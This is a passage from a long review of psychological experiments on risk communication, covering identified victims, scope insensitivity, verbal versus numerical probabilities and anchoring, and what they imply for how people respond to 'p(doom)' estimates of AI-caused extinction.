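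The 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics and $1.43 after reading both. Adding statistics to Rokia's story cut the average donation by 40%. This is the closest result in the literature to the claim that adding a number to a warning makes it feel less urgent. Small and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Statistics might make people calculate, which weakens sympathy, or learning about millions of other hungry people might make a few dollars seem pointless.

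An experiment with 165 people tested whether doing calculations affects giving. Before being asked for money, half of them solved problems such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. The other half wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". The calculation group gave less to Rokia than the feelings group did, but the two groups gave nearly the same amount in response to the statistics. Because everyone did one of the tasks, calculating may have lowered giving to Rokia, or writing about feelings may have raised it. Calculating is the more likely cause, because the feelings group gave Rokia $2.34, almost the same as in the earlier experiment, where people did neither task.

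In a separate study, Small and colleagues taught some participants that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. The lesson narrowed that gap mainly by reducing the average gift to Rokia, the identified victim, from $2.83 to $1.36. The average gift from participants shown statistics barely changed, at $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it.

Slovic suggests that compassion may peak at one victim and start to fall at two. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this fall from a levelling off. Slovic cites Kogut and Ritov, who found that people gave more to one sick child than to a group of eight when the total cost of treatment was the same. But when people had to choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Slovic also cites a Swedish study in which students gave less to Rokia and a boy called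 Moussa together than to either child alone.

### The failed replications

In 2024, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated and extended the study by Small and colleagues. They found no support for the identified-victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to statistical or unidentified victims. Identification explained almost none of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as a failure in its entry on the original study, *Sympathy and callousness*.

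Other evidence supports this. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments, found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. When researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, hypothetical donations did not depend on whether there was one child or eight, or on whether participants saw names and photographs. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper from VU Amsterdam, not yet peer reviewed, which reports that the effect has also failed to appear in field experiments.

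The original result now has little support as a general rule about giving. It came from about fifty people in each group, and the larger tests suggest that an identified child does not raise donations on average. If so, there was no extra sympathy for statistics to reduce, and the lower giving after the combined letter may have been chance. FORRT lists no other replication of the paper, so the experiment with the sums has no independent support there. That experiment also depends on Rokia arousing sympathy that statistics do not. The refugee-camp experiments tested a different effect, so these failures do not refute them. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still holds that a life loses value when it is one of many.

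### Birds in oil ponds

Economists encountered a similar problem when they tried to price environmental damage. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The mean answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This became a standard example of scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a benefit or harm at nearly the same amount even when its size differs greatly.

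A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean payment by a tenth. Psychic numbing cannot account for such a small increase, because a curve with β = 0.5 predicts a tenfold one. Fitting the bird result would take an exponent of about 0.02. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed that people put a price on a mental picture of one oil-soaked bird, which stays the same however many birds die. On this explanation, people neglect the number because they are responding to a vivid image, and the number does not weaken that image.

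Valuation researchers replied that the survey was a poor test. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that it also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Respondents who thought in proportions therefore saw almost no difference between the losses. Richard Carson's 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, covered more than thirty studies, and most found that people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. Carson argued that insensitivity often results from vague descriptions or from programmes that respondents do not believe would work.

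Scope insensitivity is therefore not inevitable, but a statistically significant difference in what people will pay can still be far from proportional to the number protected. If people would pay $50 to protect one lake and $60 to protect ten, a large survey will detect the difference. Some of the shortfall is reasonable, because households may value the first protected lake more than the tenth. Carson's conditions are hard for warnings about AI to meet. A reader who sees p(doom) in a headline gets no careful description of the outcome and no specific policy to pay for, so the bird survey may better predict how she will respond.

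### Extinction compared with near-extinction

An AI catastrophe that killed most people would differ from extinction because the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public agrees, using 2,507 participants from the British and American public and from British student samples.

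Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three futures: one without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Participants then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Most thought that humanity should prevent extinction, and most ranked it worst. But fewer than a quarter of those who read the plain version thought the step from 80% to everyone was the greater loss, which is what Schubert and colleagues mean by finding extinction "uniquely bad".

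Someone who values every life equally and counts only the people now alive will also say that the first step is worse, because it kills four times as many people as the second, so this result is not evidence of psychic numbing. The β = 0.5 curve makes the difference larger, assigning 89% of the total loss to the first 80% of deaths, but it leads to the same answer. A person who finds extinction uniquely bad has to care about something besides the number of deaths, such as the future that humanity would lose.

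Schubert and colleagues varied the scenario to see what people were focusing on. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras, when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, or when they were asked to consider the long-term consequences. A large majority found it uniquely bad when they read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and much better future. This suggests that people reading the original version were thinking mainly of immediate death and suffering.

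The study addresses the outcome Hubinger warns about more directly than research on birds or refugee camps does. It suggests that many people would see AI killing everyone as somewhat worse than AI killing most people, but not as a different kind of disaster. Adding a percentage to the warning is unlikely to change that judgment, because a percentage does not prompt anyone to think about the long-term future. However, participants compared outcomes without probabilities, and they may still want governments to do a great deal to prevent extinction.

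### From victim counts to probabilities

These findings about victim counts do not show that stating a probability lowers urgency. Suppose a person's concern equals the decision weight of the probability times the value of the lives at stake, w(p) × N^β. Two warnings of extinction, one at 10% and one at 1%, have the same N, so N^β cancels and the ratio of concern is w(0.10)/w(0.01). Numbness to large death tolls could make extinction less frightening than its size warrants, but it would do so by the same factor at every probability and in a warning that gives no probability.

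Numbing would matter if people converted the probability into a number of expected deaths. A 10% risk means ten times as many expected deaths as a 1% risk, but at β = 0.5 those deaths have only 3.2 times the value. The same curve implies that presenting the 10% estimate as 820 million expected deaths would increase concern, because the square root of 820 million is about 28,600, while a tenth of the square root of 8.2 billion is about 9,100. None of the experiments tested this, and a sceptical audience might object to treating an average over possible futures as a death toll.

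Other mechanisms could apply to a probability, though the evidence for them is weak. Slovic argues that numbers are too abstract to produce the images that arouse feeling, and a percentage is as abstract as a death toll. A percentage could also lead people to calculate, as the five arithmetic problems in the Rokia experiment did, but a single figure requires much less calculation. That experiment also measured donations to a stranger, whereas a person who hears that AI could kill everyone is among the possible victims, so fear for herself may matter more than sympathy.

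The effect of a percentage is even less likely to come from readers losing an individual to picture. Hubinger's warning refers to "all humans" and describes no individual, so adding ">10%" doesn't take one away. A percentage might weaken a story about one family's last days, as statistics appeared to weaken Rokia's story, but the failed replications make even that doubtful.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more once the recipient had been chosen, even though they learned nothing about that person. In one experiment, donors to a housing charity gave more when told that a family "has been selected" than when told it "will be selected". Uncertainty about who will be harmed does not fit extinction well either, because everyone would be a victim. It is uncertain whether extinction will happen, but that is equally uncertain whether or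 not a warning includes a percentage.

A percentage might instead lower concern if it falls near the bottom of the scale. In a study described by Slovic, students supported an airport-safety measure more strongly when it would save 98% of 150 lives than when it would save 150 lives. Slovic attributes this to 98% being obviously close to the maximum, while 150 lives are hard to evaluate without a comparison. A 10% chance of extinction is near the bottom of the same scale, so a listener might consider it low without thinking about what would happen. But the students were judging a share of lives saved, and people may judge a probability of death differently.

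The refugee-camp experiment provides a more direct test because it also varied the chance that the plane's equipment would work, which was 60% in some scenarios and 100% in others. The higher probability raised expected lives saved by two-thirds, but the rated benefit rose only from 5.33 to 5.67 and the share of decisions to send the plane from 74% to 78%. Even students who saw both probabilities responded weakly to the difference, as probability neglect would predict. The experiment does not show that stating a probability reduces concern, because every scenario included one.

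## Experiments that compare words, percentages and frequencies

Warnings that give no percentage usually still describe a likelihood in words. When Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, listeners had to decide for themselves how large that risk was. Researchers call such phrases verbal probabilities and have compared them with percentages and with counts such as "1 in 10". These experiments are more relevant to p(doom) than research on death tolls is, because they keep the danger the same and change only how its likelihood is stated. Most of them concern climate, intelligence reports or medicine, and they measure what people understand more often than what they fear or do.

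### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had co-founded the CIA office behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. The probabilities they had in mind ranged from about 20% to 80%.

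The board members had agreed on a phrase but not on how great the danger was. A public statement that AI poses a "serious risk" of extinction could hide the same disagreement, because people who put the chance at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. Kent proposed a chart that tied a handful of phrases to odds. He also wanted analysts to use "possible" without a modifier only for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate p(doom), then under Kent's rule Hinton should call extinction "possible" and give no odds. Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the whole scheme, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Shendruk makes much the same complaint about Hubinger's percentage.

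Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about most other expressions. More recently, *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) reports that some people think an "unlikely" event has a 5% chance of happening, while others think the chance is 50%.

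Readers often misinterpret probability phrases even when they can look up the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors had in mind. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, reports that only 27% of the answers matched the official ranges when participants could look them up through a link, which they clicked about one time in eight. The share rose to 40% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase.

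Another approach is to redefine the phrases to match how readers interpret them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues used the answers of more than 330 Americans to set new ranges for four of the IPCC's phrases. They then compared these ranges with how British and Australian readers interpreted the phrases in the same eight sentences. Between 41% and 50% of the readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, depending on the country and the method, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own ranges.

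### Ten percent in official language

Several organisations now have a scale like Kent's. The IPCC's comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). American intelligence analysts use the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). All of these scales put a 10% chance under a phrase that most people would find reassuring.

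| Scale | Phrase for a 10% chance | Range the phrase covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart, in Kent | almost certainly not | about 2–12% |
| IPCC, in Mastrandrea and colleagues | very unlikely, or unlikely | 0–10%, or 0–33% |
| US intelligence, in ODNI | very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence, in UK government | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Ranges fitted to readers, in Ho and colleagues | very unlikely | 0–15% |

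American intelligence analysts could write Hubinger's forecast as "It is very unlikely that AI will kill all humans within the next decade." His ">10%" could mean a higher figure, but "very unlikely" covers anything up to 20%. Amodei's 25% would be "unlikely" on both the American and the British scale. Irving's 50% would be a "roughly even chance" on the American scale, but the British scale has no phrase for it, because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%.

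Other professions use more alarming words for the same probability. In one study of the risks of a cancer treatment, the label "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10". By convention, a doctor may call a 10% chance of a side effect common, while an analyst calls a 10% chance of an attack very unlikely. Neither convention accounts for how bad the outcome would be.

According to the British guidance, analysts use words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgments that mostly do not rest on quantitative data. A P(doom) figure has the same problem. But readers who know the yardstick can turn "highly unlikely" back into 10–20%, so they lose little information, while other readers get only the everyday meaning.

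That reader may well infer a probability above 10%. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota note that, on average, people take "very unlikely" to mean more than the IPCC's 10%. If concern depended only on the inferred probability, the official phrase might therefore cause slightly more concern than the number. The argument for expecting less concern relies on another property of the words.

### Directionality

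"There is a small chance of a flood" and "a flood is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the flood happening and the second to it not happening. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality, which is positive for phrases such as "a small chance" and negative for phrases such as "unlikely". Researchers can measure it by asking people to continue a sentence. People tend to continue "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because" by writing that the area is far from the river, and "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because" by writing that it is close to the river.

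*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 301 British residents that compared two negative phrases that the IPCC recommends with two positive ones. Participants inferred similar probabilities from all four. They also looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by...".

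| Phrase | Average probability inferred | Chose a reason against the flood | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The last column suggests that people associate "unlikely" with outcomes that no scientific model supports. In a follow-up with 481 participants, 60% chose such an outcome for "unlikely" and 11% for "a small possibility". Most of them could read the graph correctly, so misunderstanding the data does not explain the choice. If the same holds for AI, a listener who hears that extinction is "very unlikely" may conclude that the idea comes from the fringe of the field. Hearing that more than a thousand researchers gave a median answer of 10% would not suggest that.

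Negative phrases also made scientists seem to disagree. Juanchich and colleagues showed 414 people newspaper headlines about climate forecasts and asked how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each. Participants gave higher estimates for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely". The difference was more than a standard deviation for a headline about rising temperatures in Australia, but only a fifth of one for a headline about falling rainfall in Africa. One reason may be that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In earlier research, speakers tended to describe a 30% probability as "unlikely" after somebody else had said 50%, and as "a chance" after hearing 10%. A researcher whose p(doom) is 10% could call extinction unlikely when arguing with Irving and a real chance when arguing with a sceptic.

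Even low percentages affect readers more like the positive phrases do. Juanchich and colleagues gave 802 people one of four versions of an IPCC forecast about warming of 3°C. Those who read that it had a 10–33% probability or "a small probability" focused on the possibility that it would happen. Those who read that it was "unlikely", or that warming was "likely" to stay below 3°C, focused on the possibility that it would not. Restating Hubinger's estimate as an almost 90% chance that humanity survives the decade would probably have a similar effect to saying that warming was "likely" to stay below 3°C, although it would use a percentage instead of the word "likely".

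Official wording can be expected to reduce urgency more than the number does, mainly because people take "more than 10%" to mean that something might happen and "very unlikely" to mean that it probably won't. For someone who thinks p(doom) makes the danger sound debatable, the case for dropping it therefore depends on what would replace it. "AI could kill all humans", with no likelihood given, also has positive directionality, but none of these experiments included a version like that.

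### Forecasts and the advice people hear in them

Directionality can also turn a forecast into advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked participants to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said the price was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or put the chance at about 20% or 70%. Participants then learned that they had followed the forecast, by investing or staying out, and whether the price had gone up or down. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

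Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters who called an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than forecasters who gave it a 20% chance. Collins and Mandel wanted to explain this result. Jenkins and colleagues had tested only forecasts that turned out wrong, so the result might mean that people prefer numbers, or that "unlikely" did more damage because it sounded like advice to ignore the event.

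The results favoured the second explanation. After a low-probability forecast, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" if the shares rose, but less if they did not. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts, where "likely" and "70%" point in the same direction. Collins and Mandel found this pattern with 258 participants and again with 601.

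In the larger experiment, participants also rated how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and a recommendation, before they learned the outcome. Low forecasts in words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while forecasts in numbers did the reverse. (Collins and Mandel contradict themselves on whether low forecasts gave clearer recommendations in words or in numbers. They report that numbers were clearer in their results, but that words were clearer in their discussion. Only the latter fits their explanation.) Participants' ratings of the adviser depended strongly on whether the recommendation they had heard turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel took this into account, how close the stated probability had been to the truth hardly affected the ratings.

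The reasoning about shares also applies to extinction, although the two are very different. Calling extinction from AI "very unlikely" would sound like advice not to regulate AI, whereas saying "10%" lets listeners decide what a chance of that size calls for. That helps if they think about the stakes, but it is a drawback for a campaigner who wants a particular response. The effect on credibility is also lopsided, because nobody would be alive to blame a forecaster who wrongly dismissed extinction. If the decade passes safely, people may give more credit to forecasters who said "very unlikely" than to those who said "10%", although both made the same forecast.

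### How severity changes the meaning of a phrase

Wintle and colleagues note that a hazard's severity affects how people interpret vague likelihoods, so "unlikely" can mean something different for an infection than for a death. Adam Harris and Adam Corner tested this in 2011 with environmental risks, keeping the underlying frequency of the events constant. People interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse. This suggests some people would take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes human extinction than when it describes a delayed train.

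Rarity tends to work in the opposite direction. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota point out that carrying an umbrella can be sensible when rain is "unlikely" in London but not when it is "unlikely" in Madrid, because people combine the phrase with what they already know about the weather. Human extinction has never happened, so a listener may start by assuming that its chance is close to zero. It is hard to predict which influence would be stronger for AI. A percentage leaves much less room for either influence, although a listener may still disbelieve it.

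### Percentages and frequencies

Stating a risk as a frequency instead of a percentage can change professional decisions. In a 2000 study, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Among those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act after release, 21% refused to discharge him. The refusal rate was 41% among those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit such an act.

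Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to mental images. In follow-up studies, a chance of 10% or 20% led people to picture one man who would probably harm nobody, while the frequency led them to picture the patients who became violent. This supports the suspicion that a percentage can weaken the emotional effect of a warning, but only compared with a frequency. Both groups received a numerical probability, so the study cannot show how clinicians would have reacted to a warning without one.

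It is also unclear what people would picture if AI risk were given as a frequency. Among 100 patients like Mr Jones, some do become violent, but there is only one humanity, and it cannot go extinct in 10 cases out of 100. The airliner comparison in Axios avoids this problem by describing a fleet of planes in which one in ten crashes. A careless reader might also take "1 in 10" to mean that a tenth of humanity will die.

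Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that frequencies can lead people to judge the smaller of two risks as greater. His participants rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They seem to have responded to the number of deaths and neglected the size of the group. If so, "1,000 in 10,000" should sound worse than "10 in 100", an equal risk.

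Research on the "1 in X" format suggests the opposite. Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people judged a medical risk of 1 in 200 to be larger than an equal risk of 5 in 1,000. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but found it smaller than in the original study. The two lines of research don't strictly conflict, since a lone "1" may make people think of themselves or of one particular victim. Together they make it unwise to claim that frequencies are generally more alarming than percentages, or that bigger numbers are always more alarming than smaller ones.

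These results give modest grounds to expect that a p(doom) stated as a natural frequency ("1 in 10") would worry people more than the same figure stated as a percentage ("10%"). But the risks in the experiments fell on patients or on members of the public at large, and the effect might not occur for an event that happens to everyone or to no one.

### Numbers combined with words or stories

Giving both the phrase and the number seems to offer the benefits of each. Wintle and colleagues tested this on 924 people, mostly Australians, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how much the probability range each participant inferred overlapped with the official range in ICD 203. The average overlap was 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase and 32% when participants saw only the phrase. Putting the range behind a link, or in a box that appeared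 under the mouse pointer, did not produce a similar improvement.

That comparison had no group that saw numbers alone, but a later test of NATO's scale included one. In that test, 1,202 Americans and Canadians read a fictional forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Each participant saw the likelihood as a phrase ("unlikely" or "likely"), as a phrase with its numerical range (10–40% for "unlikely"), or as the range alone. Among those who saw only a phrase, the median estimate was at or near 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely". About half of this group had seen NATO's numerical ranges at the start, but this made no significant difference to their best estimates. Including the range in the forecast made estimates much more accurate, and adding the phrase to it made no further difference.

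About 11% of those who read only a phrase answered 50% and gave no margin around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The people who gave this answer may not have translated the words into a probability. Such a reader would learn the writer's attitude from "very unlikely" in a warning about AI, but very little about the odds.

Adding a word to a number can make people's risk estimates less accurate. In the study of cancer treatment mentioned above, Knapp and colleagues (2016) compared "common" plus "up to 1 in 10" with the number alone. Participants overestimated the risk in both cases, but by far more when the word was included. Similarly, "very unlikely (more than 10%)" might lower a listener's estimate of p(doom), although the NATO results suggest that it would not, since the phrase had no effect once the range was present. The results may differ because "up to 1 in 10"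 gives only an upper limit, so people rely more on the word.

Most warnings about AI also come with a story or an argument. In 2009, Nathan Dieckmann, Slovic and Ellen Peters studied how people use forecasts of terrorist attacks when some give only a likelihood and others add narrative evidence. Without a narrative, people at all levels of skill with numbers used the stated likelihood. With one, more numerate people gave more weight to the likelihood and less numerate people to the narrative. When there was a narrative, participants also used the likelihood better if it was given as a percentage than as a frequency or a phrase.

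If this carries over to AI, people who are comfortable with numbers will compare Hubinger's 10% with other risks they know, while less comfortable readers of the same article will remember that Coxon resigned and what he accused the companies of. The percentage might not change how strong the warning seems to the less comfortable readers, because they pay it little attention. This resembles probability neglect, but is caused by difficulty with numbers rather than fear.

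### Worry, priority and action

People can understand a forecast better and focus more on the danger without becoming more worried. In the experiment with the four versions of the IPCC forecast, Juanchich and colleagues also asked participants how concerned the forecast made them. They expected the wording to affect concern, but found no significant difference between "unlikely", "a small probability", the 10–33% range and the "likely" version. One participant said the negative wording could itself cause alarm, by suggesting that the scientists were denying how serious the problem was. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a number worries people more or less than a phrase, and it counts against a large effect in either direction. However, the forecast was about 3°C of warming, and many British people already had an opinion on that.

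Their next experiment, with 873 people, did find more concern about climate change after positive phrases than after negative ones when the forecast was about temperature. It compared two kinds of phrase, so it did not settle the question about percentages. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich suggests that calling a 20% chance of extreme weather "unlikely" may leave people "less willing to support actions" against it. This is plausible, but it is inferred from questions about attention, scientific agreement, evidence and concern.

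Role-playing studies provide some evidence on action. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota asked participants to decide whether to take precautions based on forecasts, and positive phrases made them less likely to fail to intervene when they needed to. Participants found the negative phrases more useful for making a decision, which fits Collins and Mandel's finding that such words sound like advice, but they trusted the positive ones more. Juanchich and colleagues report that players of a computer game about landslides were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". These results and the clinicians' refusals to discharge Mr Jones are the only ones here in which the format changed a decision, and all the decisions were hypothetical.

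In each experiment, the person could act on the danger directly, by evacuating people or keeping a patient in hospital. A voter who hears a p(doom) estimate has no equivalent choice and has to weigh AI against inflation, healthcare and her other priorities for government. None of the experiments asked participants to rank the danger against other problems or say what they would give up to reduce it.

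## Experiments on expert estimates: anchoring, agreement and dispute

An expert who states a p(doom) gives listeners a starting point for their own estimates. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's answers move towards such a starting point, even when it has nothing to do with the question. This effect, called anchoring, is the main reason to expect a percentage to set listeners' level of concern. But most anchoring experiments measured only what people estimate, and few measured what they would do. Listeners also usually hear an estimate of AI risk disputed soon after they hear it.

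### Anchoring and its size

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Later experiments on anchoring commonly use the same design.

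Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to measure the pull in 1995. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, and then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants. The anchoring index compares how far the answers moved with how far apart the anchors were:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

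For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. The index would be 0 if the anchors had no effect and 1 if the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The same calculation works for other experiments, including a study of medical judgments, *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), and a study of estate agents described in the psychologist Scott Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. The first row below uses medians, and the others use averages.

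| Estimate | Low and high anchor | Answer after each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10%, 65% | 25%, 45% | 0.36 |
| Chance of HIV infection, by patients | 1%, 90% | 43%, 64% | 0.24 |
| Chance of a blood clot in the lung, by doctors | 1%, 90% | 23%, 53% | 0.34 |
| Value of a house, by estate agents | $119,900, $149,900 | $114,204, $128,754 | 0.49 |

If the anchoring index for p(doom) were 0.3, people who heard 50% would give estimates about 12 percentage points higher than people who heard 10%. Hearing 10% instead of 1% would raise estimates by just under 3 points. These are rough guesses, partly because experimenters make participants compare the anchor with their own view, and newspaper readers may never do that.

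The anchors in the first three rows were also arbitrary, whereas Hubinger gave his 10% as a considered opinion, which a reader may reasonably treat as evidence. An experiment could separate learning from anchoring by telling half the participants that the 10% came from a researcher and the other half that it came from a random number generator.

Brewer and colleagues discuss one explanation of anchoring, in which people briefly test whether the anchor could be the right answer. This brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor, which they still have in mind when they make their own estimate. Someone who considers whether the chance of extinction is above or below 50% would think of ways in which AI could escape control. If this explanation is right, a high p(doom) might make people think more about the danger as well as raise their estimates.

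### Anchors and the fear of nuclear war

Anchors affect estimates of how many United Nations members are African, a question few people care about. Plous wanted to know whether they also affect estimates of something people dread and have thought about, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. Some first said whether the chance was above or below 1%. Others answered the same question about 90%, or 99% in one version. Another group saw no anchor. Everyone then gave a best estimate as a percentage.

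Plous published the results in 1989 as *Thinking the unthinkable*. People who saw a 1% anchor gave lower estimates than those who saw no anchor, and people who saw 90% or 99% gave higher ones. It made no significant difference whether he asked for the chance that war would happen or the chance that it would not. People who knew more about nuclear issues, or were more concerned about nuclear war, seemed just as susceptible to anchoring.

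This experiment closely parallels the choice of whether to include a number in a warning, because one group answered without being given one. It confirms that a number can move estimates in either direction, so the effect of p(doom) will depend on listeners' initial estimates. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated the national median at 15%, but the most common answer at about 1%. Because initial estimates vary so much, hearing 10% could bring people's answers closer together and hardly change the average.

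Plous measured how anchoring changed people's estimates, but not whether it changed how worried they were. He asked about their concern to see whether it protected them from anchoring, so he treated it as something they already felt before the survey. The 90% question may therefore have raised a respondent's estimate without making them more afraid of war.

Very extreme anchors can work too. George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and found that such anchors had as much effect as plausible ones. Plous concludes that negotiators and politicians will generally do best by taking extreme positions. A campaigner who followed this advice would claim a p(doom) of 99%, but could lose the audience's trust by doing so. The temperature study didn't involve this risk, because the 558 degrees appeared in a questionnaire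 and nobody claimed it was true.

People can also spread an anchor by arguing against it. In 1986 a newspaper columnist criticised missile defence by writing that even a system effective against 99% of the Soviet arsenal might not be good enough. Plous points out that this gave readers a very high figure for the system's effectiveness. Shendruk takes a similar risk when she repeats Hubinger's 10% to dismiss it, since readers may remember the figure without her objection.

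Protecting people from anchors is hard. Brewer and colleagues describe experiments in which Timothy Wilson and others offered $50 for the most accurate answer, warned participants that the anchor would bias them, and told them in which direction. None of this removed the effect. According to the review chapter *Anchoring effect*, people's estimates usually move towards the anchor even when they try to resist it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, reduced the effect in two studies by getting people to consider why the anchor might be wrong. A news article that gives reasons for thinking 10% too high or too low might also reduce it, but one that only reports that critics disagree probably would not.

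### Higher estimates, same decisions

Brewer and colleagues tested whether changing someone's estimate also changes what they choose to do. They asked 99 patients with HIV to imagine that a condom had broken during sex with an uninfected partner. Each patient said whether the chance of infection was above or below a given figure, either 1% or 90%, and then gave an estimate. They also ticked the options they would recommend to the partner, from doing nothing to starting preventive drugs. In a second experiment, 191 doctors in Iowa did the same for a patient who might have a blood clot in the lung.

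The anchors had large effects on the doctors' estimates (see table) but no significant effect on their choice of treatment in either experiment. Doctors given the 90% anchor put the chance of a clot at 53% on average, more than twice the average for those given the 1% anchor, but they did not treat the patient more aggressively. Telling some of the doctors that a patients' group would review their answers did not reduce the anchoring.

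In both experiments, people who gave higher estimates tended to recommend more aggressive treatment, but the anchor's effect on estimates did not carry over to treatment choices. One possible reason is contrast. A patient who has just considered 1% may find his own estimate of 43% alarming, while one who has just considered 90% may find 64% a relief. Consistent with this, among patients who gave the same estimate, those who had seen the low anchor chose more aggressive treatment.

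Another possible explanation is that people act once a risk passes some threshold, and raising their estimate further doesn't change what they do. Of the 174 doctors whose answers Brewer and colleagues analysed, 112 would have ordered tests and done nothing more. Testing for a potentially fatal clot makes sense whether the chance of one is 23% or 53%. Voters with a similar threshold for safety rules might give a pollster a higher p(doom) and still vote as before.

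Anchors do sometimes influence behaviour. In 1986, Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake found that arbitrary numbers changed people's predictions of how well they would solve problems, and that these predictions affected how long they persisted. But persisting at a puzzle demands little and depends directly on a person's confidence. A decision on AI policy is more like the doctors' choice of treatment, and the evidence from the doctors gives little reason to think that a larger number alone would change a policy decision.

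### How the question creates the number

The p(doom) that members of the public give depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. FRI later gave people from the same sample about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

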